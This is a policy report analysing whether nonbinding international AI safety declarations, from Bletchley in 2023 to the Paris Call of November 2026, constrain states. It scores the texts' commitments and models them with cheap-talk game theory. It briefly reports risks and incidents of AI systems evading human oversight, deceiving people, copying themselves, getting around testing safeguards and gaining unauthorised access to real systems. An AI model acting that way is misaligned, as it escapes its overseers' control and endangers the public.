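# How nonbinding AI safety declarations could constrain states, and how to tell whether they do

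## The declarations and what it would mean for them to bind

Since November 2023, governments have issued joint declarations on the dangers and benefits of artificial intelligence. Most came out of a series of international summits. Britain convened the first at Bletchley Park, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later ones. Much of this diplomacy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, the kind that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build. All of the declarations are nonbinding, so governments endorse them politically but take on no legal duty to carry them out. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about whether such declarations constrain states anyway. The disagreement matters here because no global treaty governs frontier AI.

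### Why governments choose the weaker form

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. If a state breaches one, the other parties may demand reparation, suspend their own obligations or, where the treaty provides for it, go to a tribunal. To join, a state usually signs and later ratifies, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament (in the United States, the approval of two-thirds of the senators present). A political declaration creates no such legal obligations and needs no ratification. Ministers or heads of government agree on a text and put their countries' names to it, and the commitment rests on their having made it in public.

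The obvious attraction of nonbinding declarations is speed, since ratifying a treaty commonly takes governments years. Five days before the Paris summit of February 2025 opened, the Council of the European Union asked member governments whether the European Commission could endorse the summit's statement on the Union's behalf (*Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). The request, labelled "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument), set a deadline of noon the next day. The Council extended the deadline twice, but the vote still closed at 19:09 on 6 February, less than a day and a half after the request, with all 27 delegations in favour (*End of written procedure*, 2025).

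The same vote shows how much freedom the weaker form leaves states. Italy voted yes but attached a note reserving the right to decide later whether to join the "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", one of the few concrete projects in the statement, because too few details were available. The countries that endorsed the Bletchley declaration wrote this freedom into the text, recognising that "our approaches may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Countries can also join later with little formality, as New Zealand did almost a year after Bletchley. And a treaty drafted around the models of 2023 would need redrafting by now, whereas states can issue a new declaration at another summit.

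Governments can also sign a nonbinding declaration together despite deep disagreements. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation in New Delhi, declared "We totally reject global governance of AI", but the United States still signed the summit's declaration, Free Malaysia Today reported. A binding treaty would have forced the United States to choose between that position and signing. Some people who want such a treaty still see nonbinding declarations as a useful first step. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns on AI safety, called the New Delhi commitments "not completely inconsequential" and urged countries to build binding law on top of them.

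### The texts and who endorsed them

Six texts matter most, and press counts of their endorsers often conflict. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government lists 28 countries and the European Union. At Seoul, leaders agreed the Seoul Declaration, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The next day, ministers agreed a longer statement, and the UK government named its signatories in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. For the later texts, the table uses the lists from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) and the President of the Republic of Finland, in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

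| Text | Date | Endorsers on the official list | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 | Russia |
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May 2024 | Leaders of 10 countries and the EU | China, India |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China, Brazil, Ireland |
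| Paris Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China and India | United States, United Kingdom |
| New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 21 February 2026 (release) | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD, a UN agency), including the United States, China and Russia | Nigeria, South Africa, Türkiye |
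| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 21 September 2026 | At launch, 22 leaders, from 20 countries and the European Commission; open to more | United States, China, United Kingdom, France, India, Japan |

Published figures for how many joined the New Delhi Declaration range from 86 to 92, but each was right on its day. Free Malaysia Today reported 86 countries on the day of release. Adding the EU and IFAD gives the 88 countries and organisations in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Bangladesh makes 89, the number of names on the copy at the Embassy of India, Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala bring the total to 91, the figure in a 24 February report from the Indian news agency IANS, *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's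 list adds Colombia, making 92.

The count for Paris is less clear. Within days of the summit, Climate Action counted 61 countries, three more than the Canadian copy, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, in the trade publication HRD, gave 64 signatories without separating states from organisations. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists 73 entries, but 15 are organisations, including the company Hugging Face and the university Sciences Po, and Estonia appears twice. Fifty-eight is best read as the number of countries on one government's copy, with a few probably added later.

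The September 2026 call had 22 signatories from 20 countries, according to the Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The number of countries is lower because Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed as head of the European Commission. The call stayed open for endorsement, so the list of absentees applies only to the launch.

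Only Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore and the EU appear on all six lists. The United States and China, home to the companies that build most of the leading models, appear together on two, Bletchley and New Delhi. Russia appears only on New Delhi. A country's absence from a list is not always a refusal. India is missing from the leaders' declaration at Seoul but endorsed the ministers' statement the next day. China sent a delegation to Seoul and joined the discussions on safety but is not among the signatories. The United States' absence from the Paris list, amid warnings that regulation could hold back innovation, is much closer to a refusal.

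In November 2026 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched a Paris Call for AI Safety, which is separate from the Paris statement of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, while the French safety group CeSIA complained that it was too weak. The British and Japanese prime ministers joined the remote meeting and Finland's president confirmed his country's support, as Libnanews reported in *International security of the AI* (2026); the French presidency announced neither a timetable nor sanctions. The table omits the call because the signatories named in these reports are mainly companies, and joining a meeting does not amount to endorsing a text.

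### A shared risk or a race

Several of these documents go beyond ordinary summit prose by using shared-risk framing, which describes advanced AI as a danger to all states at once that they must manage together. The Bletchley endorsers declared, "Many risks arising from AI are inherently international in nature", and concluded that cooperation was the best way to address those risks. The UK government (2023) presented the declaration to the press as a "shared understanding" of the good and harm frontier AI could do.

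The rival description treats AI as a race in which the first country to reach the next level gains a lasting economic and military lead, and the main danger is that another country gets there first. The Elders, which Nelson Mandela founded as a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, contrasted the two descriptions when they called AI's effects "a shared global challenge, not a race between a handful of countries or companies".

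Whether a government sees AI as a shared danger or a race affects how it judges caution. Suppose it delays a powerful model for three months of safety tests. If the danger is shared, the delay protects its own citizens and everyone else's, and it has reason to want other countries to delay too. If AI is a race, the delay gives a rival a three-month advantage, and the government benefits when a rival delays. A leader can also hold both views. She may believe that an uncontrolled system would harm every country and still press ahead because she doubts that the others would stop if she did. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had something like this in mind when he described the race as part of the shared danger, warning of a "race to the bottom on AI safety" in remarks that Asianet Newsable carried in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

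The strength of the framing varies across the six texts. It is clear at Bletchley, at Seoul (where ministers agreed to work towards shared thresholds for severe risk) and in the September 2026 call. In Paris safety was one priority among many, and in New Delhi the endorsers only noted "potential security aspects" of AI. The Paris statement also covers only civil uses of AI, as the earlier summits did, according to a note on Digital Watch's copy. That leaves out military AI, where the motive to race is probably strongest.

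A government that has agreed in writing that the risks of AI cross borders will find it harder to argue later that its handling of them is nobody else's business, even though it has not promised to do anything about them.

### What it means to bind

Lawyers call a text binding if it creates a legal duty, and none of these texts does. In the rest of this report, a declaration binds a state if endorsing it causes the state to act differently than it otherwise would have. A text can bind in one sense but not the other. If a state ratifies a treaty that requires only what it already does, the treaty binds it legally but doesn't change its decisions. A political declaration with no legal force might, in principle, change the outcome of a cabinet vote.

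The test compares what a state did with what it would have done, facing the same events, had it not endorsed the declaration. Nobody can observe that counterfactual, so people tend to substitute something they can observe, usually one of two things.

One substitute is consistency, a match between a state's words and its deeds. Consistency is easy when the words are broad, since almost any AI policy is consistent with wanting AI to be "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible". A country can even be consistent with a declaration it never endorsed. The other substitute is compliance, which means doing what the endorsers committed to do. Compliance is a stricter test because it requires a commitment definite enough to keep or break, but it doesn't show what caused the state's behavior.

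A state's compliance is neither enough to show that a declaration binds it nor necessary for the declaration to do so. A government might endorse a declaration in favour of safety testing and six months later open an AI safety institute, a public body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. It has complied, but if the finance ministry had approved the institute's budget before the summit, the declaration merely announced an earlier decision. Another government might promise to test every frontier model released in its territory and manage to test only a third of them. It has broken its promise, but if it would otherwise have tested none, the declaration still changed what it did.

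It is especially hard to judge what states would have done without these declarations, because states sign what they already meant to do, and their compliance then looks like influence. Hosts strengthen this selection effect because they want long lists of signatories and can soften a text until reluctant governments accept it. India held back the New Delhi declaration for a day to gather more names. Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw its wide endorsement, including by the United States after its refusal in Paris, as a sign that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Whatever one thinks of the industry, wide endorsement of a weak text is poor evidence that the text will change what states do.

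The other difficulty is that events can push a government towards a policy and a declaration at the same time. The leaders who issued the September 2026 call said they were prompted by recent incidents in which capable AI systems got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. If one of their governments now makes testing before release compulsory, the incidents alone might explain it. Hindustan Times, in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), pointed out that the call itself creates no testing regime, so any such rule would have to come from a separate decision, with its own causes.

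### Four accounts, and the years that test them

International-relations theory offers four accounts of what declarations do. On the cheap-talk account, declarations don't change behaviour because states can make and break them without consequence. On the audience-cost account, leaders keep public commitments because they expect a political penalty for backing out. In rhetorical entrapment, opponents use a government's stated principles against it until it accepts a policy it did not want, because refusing would contradict those principles. In a norm cascade, states quickly adopt a shared standard of proper behaviour because other states have adopted it.

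Evidence that a declaration binds states has to rule out cheap talk, which predicts that they would have acted the same way without the declaration. The other three accounts describe ways a declaration could change what states do, and these can work together or in sequence.

The test period runs from 2023 to 2025. It begins with Bletchley and is long enough for at least one undertaking to fall due, since governments at Seoul set an ambition to develop proposals on risk thresholds in time for the Paris summit. It also includes changes of government in London in 2024 and in Washington in 2025, after which new leaders inherited their predecessors' declarations. Conclusions drawn from those three years could still reflect circumstances particular to them, so the events of 2026, including New Delhi, the September call and the incidents that prompted it, serve as a check.

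## Finding a testable promise in the text

The first step in telling whether a declaration constrains a state is to look for promises in the text that the state could break. Many sentences in the AI declarations contain no such promise. Some describe a danger, while others praise an earlier summit or tell companies how to behave, and a government can sign pages of them without limiting what it does next.

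### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) compares international agreements on three scales. Obligation is how far states have legally bound themselves, so that others can judge their conduct under the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how clearly a rule defines the conduct it requires, allows or forbids. Delegation is how much authority states have given a third party, such as a court or an international agency, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and perhaps make further rules.

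An agreement can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority to anyone. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is explicitly nonbinding but moderately precise. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is legally binding but only calls on the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and disarmament. Abbott and colleagues observed that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) points out that voluntary national guidance can likewise describe a practice in more detail than a statute does, yet carry no penalty for ignoring it.

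The scales measure an agreement's form, not its effects. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition so that they could ask whether legal form improves it. A high score therefore means that outsiders could catch a state breaking its word, but the state may still break it.

All the AI declarations rank near the bottom on legal obligation, and governments made that choice early. According to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the European Commission told the Council in November 2024 that any statements for the 2025 Paris summit would be non-binding instruments. The Commission submitted the final text eleven weeks later. Since the declarations all have the same legal force, they differ in obligation only in how firmly governments worded them, which can be seen in the verbs.

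### Five questions for each sentence

A reader can ask five questions about every sentence in a declaration: who has to act (states or companies), which verb the endorsers chose, what act they named, what deadline they set, and who checks compliance. The verb determines the score for obligation, the act and deadline determine the score for precision, and the checker determines the score for delegation. Who has to act comes first because a sentence can be firm and precise and still commit the governments that endorsed it to nothing.

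The verbs in a declaration roughly indicate how strongly governments are committing themselves. When governments "recognise", "note" or "affirm" something, they state an opinion. When they "encourage" or "call for" something, they usually want somebody else to do it. "Plan", "resolve" and "will" express their own intentions, and "commit" and "agree to" are promises. Qualifiers can greatly weaken a strong verb. The Bletchley Declaration uses "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, each time letting signatories decide when action is appropriate.

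### Bletchley's warning and its assignment of responsibility

The best-known words of the Bletchley declaration, "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm", are a warning about AI models that requires no action. A government could do nothing for ten years without contradicting them. In the next sentence the endorsers affirmed that a deeper understanding of these risks was "especially urgent". They were stating an opinion and did not assign anyone a task.

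Three paragraphs later they gave the "actors" developing frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for the safety of their systems, to be met through safety testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". This time the text names an act, but it assigns the act to developers, and the governments didn't promise to make them perform it. A company that skipped its tests would fall short of the declaration, but the state that hosted it would not. On the day the declaration was published, however, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, interpreted the responsibility as also resting on the governments of the countries that house these companies. The wording allows this, because "actors" can include states. At Seoul in May 2024, leaders wrote of the "particular responsibility of organizations developing and deploying" frontier AI, as the copy from the Prime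 Minister of Canada shows. They had dropped "strong", and "organizations" fits governments less well than "actors" did.

The Bletchley governments themselves resolved to "intensify and sustain" their cooperation on frontier risks, to support an international network of safety research and to continue such research. They did not say how much they would do, so only a state that stopped altogether would clearly have broken these resolutions. The only date in the original text is in its last sentence, where the governments looked forward to meeting again in 2024, which they did.

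### Seoul's thresholds

The ministers at the AI Seoul Summit were far more specific about the danger. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they named two kinds of severe risk. A model might meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce or use chemical or biological weapons. It might also evade human oversight, for instance by getting around safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without human approval.

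They were less specific about what they would do. In the key passage, near the end of the statement, ministers "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without mitigation, and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The promise therefore includes an action by states, a product (proposals) and a deadline (10 February 2025, when the summit opened), but no one was assigned to check whether states kept it.

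This is the closest thing to a testable promise on severe risk that governments endorsed at the summits from 2023 to 2025. But the deadline applies to proposals, not agreed thresholds, and ministers described it as an ambition, so a government that missed it could truthfully say it had tried.

Others soon described the passage in firmer terms. The UK government told the press that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds", although the statement never says that countries would share them. Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* reported that the countries "have committed" to developing thresholds. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) described states as having agreed at Seoul to define risk thresholds and settle on appropriate responses to each one. The ministers had not agreed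 on any responses. Anyone who judges Seoul by such summaries will find a broken promise more easily than the official wording allows, so it is better to start with that wording.

### Paris and New Delhi

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has one short paragraph on safety. The endorsers commended the role of the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They said they would "keep addressing" the threat that AI poses to reliable information and "continue" their efforts to make AI more transparent. "Will" is a fairly strong verb, but "keep" and "continue" leave it with little force, since a government already doing a little could meet the promise by doing no more. The statement mentions neither frontier models nor the Seoul thresholds, although ministers had hoped to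 have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

One Paris commitment is easier to test. Participants "reaffirmed their commitment" to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an independent international scientific panel, and an outsider can see whether these exist. But the commitment came from the Global Digital Compact, which the UN General Assembly had already adopted, so their creation would be weak evidence of the Paris text's influence.

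At New Delhi in February 2026 the endorsers recognised "the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In this passage, governments only recognised the importance of these things, and industry may drop the measures it leads because they are voluntary. The Indian Ministry of External Affairs' copy uses "voluntary" ten times and describes initiatives or principles as "non-binding" three times. In Abbott and colleagues' list of indicators, explicitly denying any intent to be legally bound is the lowest level of obligation, and New Delhi's endorsers came close to repeating that denial in every chapter.

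### Scoring the passages

The table shows scores from 0 to 3 for these passages and for three from the autumn of 2026. For obligation, 0 is a description of the world, 1 an opinion or a request to others, 2 a statement of what the governments themselves intend, and 3 a promise by them. For precision, 0 means the passage names no act, 1 an act too broad to judge, 2 an act specific enough that an outsider would notice if it were not done, and 3 such an act with a date. For delegation, 0 means nobody checks, 1 that some authority checks companies, 2 that an independent body checks governments, and 3 that its rulings bind them. Careful readers could differ by a point on some scores.

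| Passage | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, catastrophic harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Bletchley, developers' responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 | Nothing a government does |
| Bletchley, cooperation on frontier risks | 2 | 1 | 0 | Ending cooperation altogether |
| Seoul ministers, severe-risk thresholds | 2 | 3 | 0 | No attempt at proposals by 10 February 2025 |
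| Paris 2025, information integrity and transparency | 2 | 1 | 0 | Stopping the work altogether |
| New Delhi, industry-led voluntary measures | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Call for Control, September 2026, testing before release | 1 | 2 | 0 | Nothing a government does |
| Paris Call, November 2026, safety standards | 3 | 1 | 1 | Unclear until authorities set the standards |
| Paris Call, November 2026, channels for whistleblowers | 3 | 2 | 0 | A signatory government without such a channel |

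Governments delegated almost no authority at the summits. The summits gave them a place to negotiate, which is the lowest level of delegation on Abbott and colleagues' scale for making and implementing rules. Monitoring and publicity rank higher, and binding regulations with central enforcement rank highest. No government agreed at any of these summits to let an outside body judge whether it had kept its promises.

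### How the language of shared risk faded and came back

The vocabulary changed even more than the scores. The Bletchley text uses the word "risk" 18 times, counting "risk-based", and the Seoul ministers used it more than 20 times. The Paris statement uses it once, about information integrity. The New Delhi declaration uses neither "risk" nor "safety". These counts are crude because the texts differ in length and subject, but drafting style is unlikely to explain a fall from 18 to zero. By February 2026, "potential security aspects" had replaced the 2023 reference to catastrophic harm. International cooperation was still a goal, but its purpose was now to spread the benefits of AI.

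The trade publication MeriTalk noted that the New Delhi wording matched positions of the Trump administration. Last-minute changes to the security paragraph probably didn't win the administration's endorsement. The paragraph already has its final wording in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft sent to EU delegations on 10 February, nine days before the summit gathering named in the text. Negotiators may have softened the paragraph earlier.

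The risk language returned seven months later in the September 2026 call, which the President of the Republic of Finland published. The call opens with "serious risks to safety and security" and makes three requests. Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The call has no dates and, as Hindustan Times noted, doesn't specify the thresholds. The leaders also asked companies for "mandatory" testing, which is odd because only a government can make a test mandatory, and these leaders could propose testing laws at home.

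The Paris Call of November 2026 has the firmest verbs of all. The Élysée published it as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it, according to the list in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), so it counts as a declaration by states too, although early press reports named mainly companies. The signatories called the risks of frontier models "inherently global", a phrase close to Bletchley's, and named loss of control among those risks.

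They also agreed "to publish the non-sensitive findings of our evaluations in a standardized format". This is hard to test because "our" covers governments, researchers and companies together, so each can wait for the others, and whoever holds the findings decides what is sensitive. The promise about whistleblowers is easier to test. Policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" for people who raise concerns about systemic risks. Anyone can look for such a channel in each of the nine countries, although a government whose law already provides one could keep the promise without doing anything new. The wording is weaker again on sharing information about serious incidents, which would have required governments to give something to one another. Signatories recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

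### What vagueness buys

Vaguer texts win more endorsers but contain less that can be tested. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi text, which has the lowest scores among the summit texts, and nine endorsed the Paris Call. Abbott and Snidal (2000) argued in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* that states and other actors often prefer softer arrangements because these have advantages over precise and binding law. According to Abbott and colleagues, vague wording is usually deliberate rather than a drafting failure, and soft forms are common where states disagree about the norm or guard their sovereignty closely.

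But the endorser counts overstate the point, because hosts choose whom to invite. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) records that all 28 participants at Bletchley signed, so the size of the list reflects the invitations as much as the wording. Vagueness doesn't guarantee signatures either. The 2025 Paris statement contained almost no commitments on safety, yet the United States and Britain didn't sign it. Governments can object to a text's subject even when it commits them to very little.

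*The Future of the AI Summit Series* also raises the opposite strategy, in which a smaller group of the most advanced AI nations might agree on more tangible outcomes. The Paris Call shows the difficulty. Its short list of signatories made firmer promises, but the list doesn't include the United States or China, the governments with the most power over frontier development. Some American developers signed as companies, but Google and Meta did not.

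### When opponents supply the precision

Even a vague sentence can constrain people. Abbott and colleagues gave an example they credited to the legal scholar Fred Schauer. Suppose drivers normally travel at 50 miles per hour. A limit of 55 changes nothing, but a sign that reads "drive slowly" brings them down to 40 if they take "slowly" to mean ten miles per hour below their usual speed. Precise rules can also contain precise exceptions, and governments that negotiate a number may pick one they already meet.

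The example depends on drivers who read the sign in good faith. Abbott and colleagues went on to warn that general wording usually invites self-interested interpretation, especially between states, where the governments subject to a rule are mostly the ones who interpret it and no legislature can overrule them. But other people can interpret it too. Ó hÉigeartaigh read a responsibility for safety as extending to host governments, and journalists and researchers described an ambition on thresholds as a commitment. A campaigner or a rival government can repeat such a reading until a minister has to explain why it is wrong.

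Abbott and colleagues argued that, over longer periods, nonbinding declarations can shape what states expect of one another and lead to customary law or harder legal agreements. A state's earlier endorsement may also weaken its objections to what follows. Their example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, an aspirational and not very precise text whose principles states later wrote into a binding covenant. That sequence doesn't prove that the declaration caused the covenant, since the same governments and movements pushed for both.

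For this to work, the vague principle has to favour the person who invokes it. Someone who wants compulsory testing can quote Bletchley on catastrophic harm and ask a minister what follows from it. New Delhi's wording is just as vague, but it mostly helps opponents of compulsory testing, because a government that prefers to leave testing to the companies can cite "industry-led voluntary measures" in its defence.

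## Cheap talk: promises that cost nothing

Sceptics doubt that campaigners can easily embarrass a government by quoting the Bletchley declaration to a minister. On the cheap-talk account, a government loses nothing by endorsing a declaration or by ignoring it later. Game theorists contrast such talk with a costly signal, which is hard to fake. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) compares a doctor's framed degree with a telephone message from an old friend. Patients can learn something from the degree because the doctor faces heavy penalties for misrepresenting her credentials, but anyone can leave a misleading message. Signing the New Delhi declaration was much more like leaving the message. A government that wanted to send a costly signal about AI could let foreign inspectors into its companies' data centres, which a government planning to race in secret would be unlikely to allow.

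Farrell and Rabin (1996) pointed out in *Cheap Talk* that talk doesn't directly change anyone's payoffs, but people's responses to it do. Cheap talk can therefore convey information and help states coordinate. On this account, it can't get a government to act against its own interests. Anyone who claims that audience costs, entrapment or a norm cascade constrained a state has to show that the state did something that information and coordination alone would not have brought about.

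### What a warning can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who has information and a receiver who must act on it. Applied to AI, the sender could be a government that knows how dangerous the next models are, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). The receiver is another government, which considers every level equally likely until it hears the sender's statement. It then chooses how tightly to restrain its own companies, also from 0 to 1, and wants its restraint to match the danger. The sender wants the receiver to act as if the danger were higher by an amount b, perhaps because it gains when a rival holds back. Both governments know b, and each one's loss is the square of the gap between the actual restraint and the restraint it wanted.

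The sender can't credibly announce an exact figure. With b at 0.05, a sender who knew the danger was 0.40 would announce 0.45 if the receiver believed the announcement. The receiver would learn to subtract 0.05, the sender would add another 0.05 to compensate, and so on. Farrell and Rabin explained that broad claims can avoid this problem. If the receiver recognises only a few of them, the sender can exaggerate only grossly, which might produce more restraint than even the sender wants.

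The width of these claims follows from one condition, which is that a sender on the border between two of them must be indifferent about which to make. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a lecture at MIT, turned this condition into a rule for the borders:

next border = 2 × this border − previous border + 4b

Each band is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, or 0.2 wider when b is 0.05. If the lowest of three bands has width w, then w + (w + 0.2) + (w + 0.4) must equal 1, so w is about 0.133 and the borders fall at about 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth band can't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The receiver's best response to each message is the midpoint of its band.

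| Message | Actual danger | Receiver's restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Moderate | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A sender who knows that the danger is 0.10 would like restraint of 0.15. Saying "low" leads to restraint of 0.07, which is 0.08 too little, and saying "moderate" leads to 0.30, which is 0.15 too much, so the sender truthfully says "low". As b grows, the bands become fewer and coarser. If b were 0.25, the second band would have to be one unit wider than the first, but the whole scale is only one unit long. At that value or above, the receiver learns nothing and chooses 0.5 whatever the sender says.

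Vague wording can therefore be honest. The highest band covers more than half the scale, so a government that warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" may be giving as precise a warning as others would believe. But even when b is zero and nobody has a reason to lie, there is an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender, knowing this, sends messages that carry no information. Farrell and Rabin called this outcome absurd for people who share a language, because listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

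A government that wants its rival to slow down however safe the models are can't persuade it just by calling them dangerous. The job applicant in one of Farrell and Rabin's examples has the same problem, because she wants the better-paid post whatever her ability and so an employer has no reason to believe her description of herself. The government could instead supply evidence that others can check. In Sobel's example, a pianist can prove by playing that she has a certain level of skill, but can't prove that she plays no better, since she might be holding back. Similarly, a government can demonstrate that a model helps people make a weapon, but it will struggle to prove that a model can't.

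Summits also differ from this model because no government knows the danger as the model's sender does, and because the Bletchley governments negotiated a single text. Sobel noted that a receiver can sometimes learn the whole truth by comparing the reports of two informed senders, if their biases are small enough. The American and Chinese signatures on the same warning are a weaker check, because the two governments agreed on the wording before either reported anything.

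### When a promise to hold back is worth making

Governments also use declarations to say what they intend to do. Suppose two rival governments each choose between restraining their AI developers and racing. The table gives one government's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

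Each government does best if both restrain and worst if it restrains alone. Let p be the probability that the rival restrains. The expected payoff is then 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, for racing. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 4p ≥ 2 + p, or p ≥ 2/3.

In this game, cheap talk can change what states do. A government that sees a 50 percent chance of restraint by its rival expects a payoff of 2 from restraining and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If a joint declaration raises its estimate to 70 percent, it expects 2.8 from restraining and 2.7 from racing, so it restrains. By this report's definition, the declaration has bound the government, even though the government has only followed its interests. A declaration that raised the estimate from 10 percent to 40 would not have changed the government's choice.

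Farrell and Rabin called a promise self-committing if the speaker would want to keep it once the listener believed it. "I will restrain" is self-committing, since a government that expects its rival to restrain gets 4 by restraining and only 3 by racing. They called a promise self-signalling if the speaker would want the listener to believe it only when it was true. "I will restrain" is not self-signalling, because a government that plans to race also wants its rival to restrain, so that it gets 3 instead of 2. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this objection in 1990. Honest and dishonest governments will both make the promise, so on Aumann's view the rival learns nothing from hearing it.

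Farrell and Rabin found this argument strong but suspected that talk would still help the players coordinate a good deal. Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, traced the disagreement to different standards of credibility. Farrell thought people should believe a promise if it is self-committing, whereas Aumann required it to be self-signalling too. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's conjecture in an experiment and found strong coordination when players sent a message before choosing their action, and little when they sent none. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reported another experiment, which compared cheap talk with a record of what opponents had done in the previous round. Both led to more cooperation than no information, and which worked better depended on the game.

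These results favour Farrell and Rabin, but they come from people playing for small sums with the payoffs printed in front of them. Governments have to guess each other's payoffs, and a wrong guess could do them far more harm.

If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing yields 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. Each government races even if it is certain that the other will restrain, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise to restrain is no longer self-committing, and no message helps. Farrell and Rabin add that people in experiments often cooperate anyway at moderate stakes, as if they valued cooperating with someone who cooperates, but it would be rash to expect that of governments that think national security is at stake.

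A better reason for hope is that states deal with each other repeatedly. Suppose the two governments play this second game every year, and each will race forever once the other has cheated. A government that cheats gains 1 this year but loses 2 in every later year, so it is better off keeping the promise if it values each year at least a third as much as the year before. A declaration can then help by spelling out what counts as cheating and what will follow. But the threat fails if the rival can't detect cheating, or if a single year's lead decides the contest permanently. People who describe AI as a race tend to believe that a single year's lead would do so.

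### Which game the governments think they are playing

Describing AI risks as shared is in effect a claim that the table's payoff for racing alone should be low. If the winner suffers along with everyone else, even 3 may be too high, whereas on the race view 5 may be too low. The Bletchley endorsers implied a low payoff when they called the risks "inherently international", and a promise to restrain can only work if that payoff is low.

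Small changes in the payoff from racing while a rival restrains itself matter a great deal. If that payoff is 3, a government needs to think its rival is two-thirds likely to restrain itself. At 3.5 it needs 80 percent, and at 4 it needs certainty. Making it less harmful to restrain alone also helps. If the payoff from doing so rises from 0 to 1, perhaps because a government can detect a rival's race early and catch up, then even odds are enough when the racing payoff is 3. Better monitoring might therefore do more for restraint than a more warmly worded declaration.

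A declaration can change how dangerous leaders believe AI is, and they act on those beliefs. But Aumann's objection applies here too. A government that privately puts the value of racing alone at 5 gains by convincing its rival that both of them see a shared danger, so its signature on a statement about shared risk doesn't reveal much about its real view. What its leaders tell their own defence planners is probably better evidence, since they have less reason to mislead those planners.

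A rival that values racing alone at 5 will race regardless of what it has signed. A government that thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that it faces such a rival should therefore race too, even if it sincerely supports the declaration.

### Promises that states were going to keep anyway

Even when states keep their promises, a sceptic can point to the selection effect. The states may have promised only what they already meant to do, like the government that had budgeted for its AI safety institute before the summit.

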